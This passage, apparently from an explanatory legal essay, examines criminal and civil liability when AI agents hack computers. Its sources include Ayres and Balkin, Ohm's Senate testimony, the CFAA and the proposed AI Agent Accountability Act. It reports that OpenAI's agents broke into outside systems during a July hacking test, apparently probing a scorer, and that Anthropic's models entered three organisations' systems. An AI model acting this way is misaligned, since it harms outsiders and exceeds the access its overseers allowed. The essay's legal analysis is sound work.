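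The law can already presume that someone intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of an act, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. Ayres and Balkin would apply these standards to the program's conduct, and so to the people and companies that design, deploy and use it. In defamation law, for example, American public figures must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule exists so that people are not afraid to discuss public affairs. A program has no such fear, so Ayres and Balkin think a false statement by a chatbot is more like a defective product than a journalist's mistake.

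The approach is attractive because a court can more easily find out what a company tested and which safeguards it used than what a neural network was pursuing. For the July attack, the court would ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to keep a hacking test from harming outsiders. The formal tests would still be useful evidence, since a developer that had seen its agents attack systems to learn about a scorer would know what to guard against.

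One objection is that intent separates wrongs that otherwise look alike. If the purchasing agent falsely tells a supplier that its budget is $500, the statement may be a mistake or a bluff, and fraud law treats these differently. An objective standard can require the deployer to prevent false statements, but it does not reflect why a deliberate one is worse. This matters more when the remedy is punishment than when it is compensation.

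The presumption about foreseeable consequences is the part of Ayres and Balkin's approach that is most doubtful in criminal law. Applied strictly, it would treat any foreseeable break-in as intentional, so a merely careless developer could be punished for deliberate hacking. The approach seems sounder for civil claims and regulation, where an objective standard does not require anyone to pretend that the developer wanted the harm.

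The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* favours giving AI agents their own legal duties, so that an agent could commit a wrong for which somebody else would be vicariously liable. The Institute also worries that treating an AI's act as a person's may hide important differences between the two. Under its proposal, a court would still need a way to decide whether an agent had breached its duty, and for offences of intent it would again need the formal tests.

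### Ohm's testimony and the case against prosecution

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for accountability before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He said that if a reader replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July attack, the result "would read like a criminal indictment". The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the required state of mind, which an employee who did these things would have and the agents may not.

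Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports Ohm's view that criminal law has a place, but that hacking laws could be limited by the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders. He wants Congress to amend the CFAA so that people can sue developers and deployers over an agent's attack. Since the Act already allows civil claims, the amendment would help mainly if it removed or changed the mental element. He also recommends strict liability for serious physical injury or death and, according to Liu, for damage to critical infrastructure.

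Several former prosecutors doubt that the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) supports criminal charges. Leonard Bailey, who led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA as it stands. Raj called it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the attacks. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, is more open to a case against a company that tests its agents recklessly. FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes.

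An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Alston & Bird note that it does not widen the CFAA. The order seems aimed at people who direct an agent to hack, so it does not make the July attack any easier to prosecute.

Another objection, one of principle, is that society usually reserves criminal punishment for deliberate wrongdoing because the consequences can be so severe, as Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains. A prison sentence also expresses condemnation, unlike an award of damages. Keith's *Panel* (2026) reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. The speakers added that some offences require only recklessness.

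Prosecution could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. According to Cohen and colleagues, Anthropic reviewed records of its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. A company whose executives feared prison might review or disclose less. This is a reason to protect prompt disclosure, or to punish concealment more heavily, but not to exempt all reckless tests from criminal liability.

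Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons before reducing a model's safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be a defence against a charge of recklessness. But the document is also evidence that the company knew of the risk, so it helps only if a court agrees that the risk was justified. This gives the company a reason to make the decision carefully.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

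Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill concerns hacking by AI agents, so it would not help the patient on floor 34. It would set separate standards for operators, who run agents, and for developers.

An operator would fall under the CFAA if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss", in MeriTalk's summary. Taken literally, this wording describes the agent as reckless, but recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and there is no settled way to establish that awareness in a program. Hawley's own account is clearer. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* (2026) quotes him as saying that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, the court would consider the operator's state of mind and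 would not need to assess the agent's.

A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This is close to Ayres and Balkin's approach, since "reason to know" and "reasonable" are both objective standards. It is also a low threshold for a crime, because a developer that had never noticed its agent's hacking ability could be guilty if a careful developer would have noticed it.

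Suppose the tower's purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's system without being told to. The owner, as operator, knowingly ran the agent, but would have a good defence if nothing had suggested that the agent might hack. The developer would have to show that it had no reason to know the agent could hack, or that its safeguards were reasonable. An owner who had read about earlier break-ins by the same agent and gave it unrestricted internet access would have a weaker defence.

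OpenAI was both developer and operator in July. It was testing its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly have denied knowing about that ability, and a case under the developer standard would have depended on whether its safeguards were reasonable. But Congress could not use the new offences to punish the July attack, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

The federal Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. Murphy says heads of large AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". Under the current CFAA, a first offence of recklessly causing damage can carry up to five years in prison if losses reach $5,000. An executive would still need to have had the required state of mind, and in a large company the people who know most about an agent may be several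 levels below the chief executive.

Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, and it faces the same deadline as the AI Kill Switch Act, 3 January 2027. Hawley disagrees with many Republicans on the subject, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.
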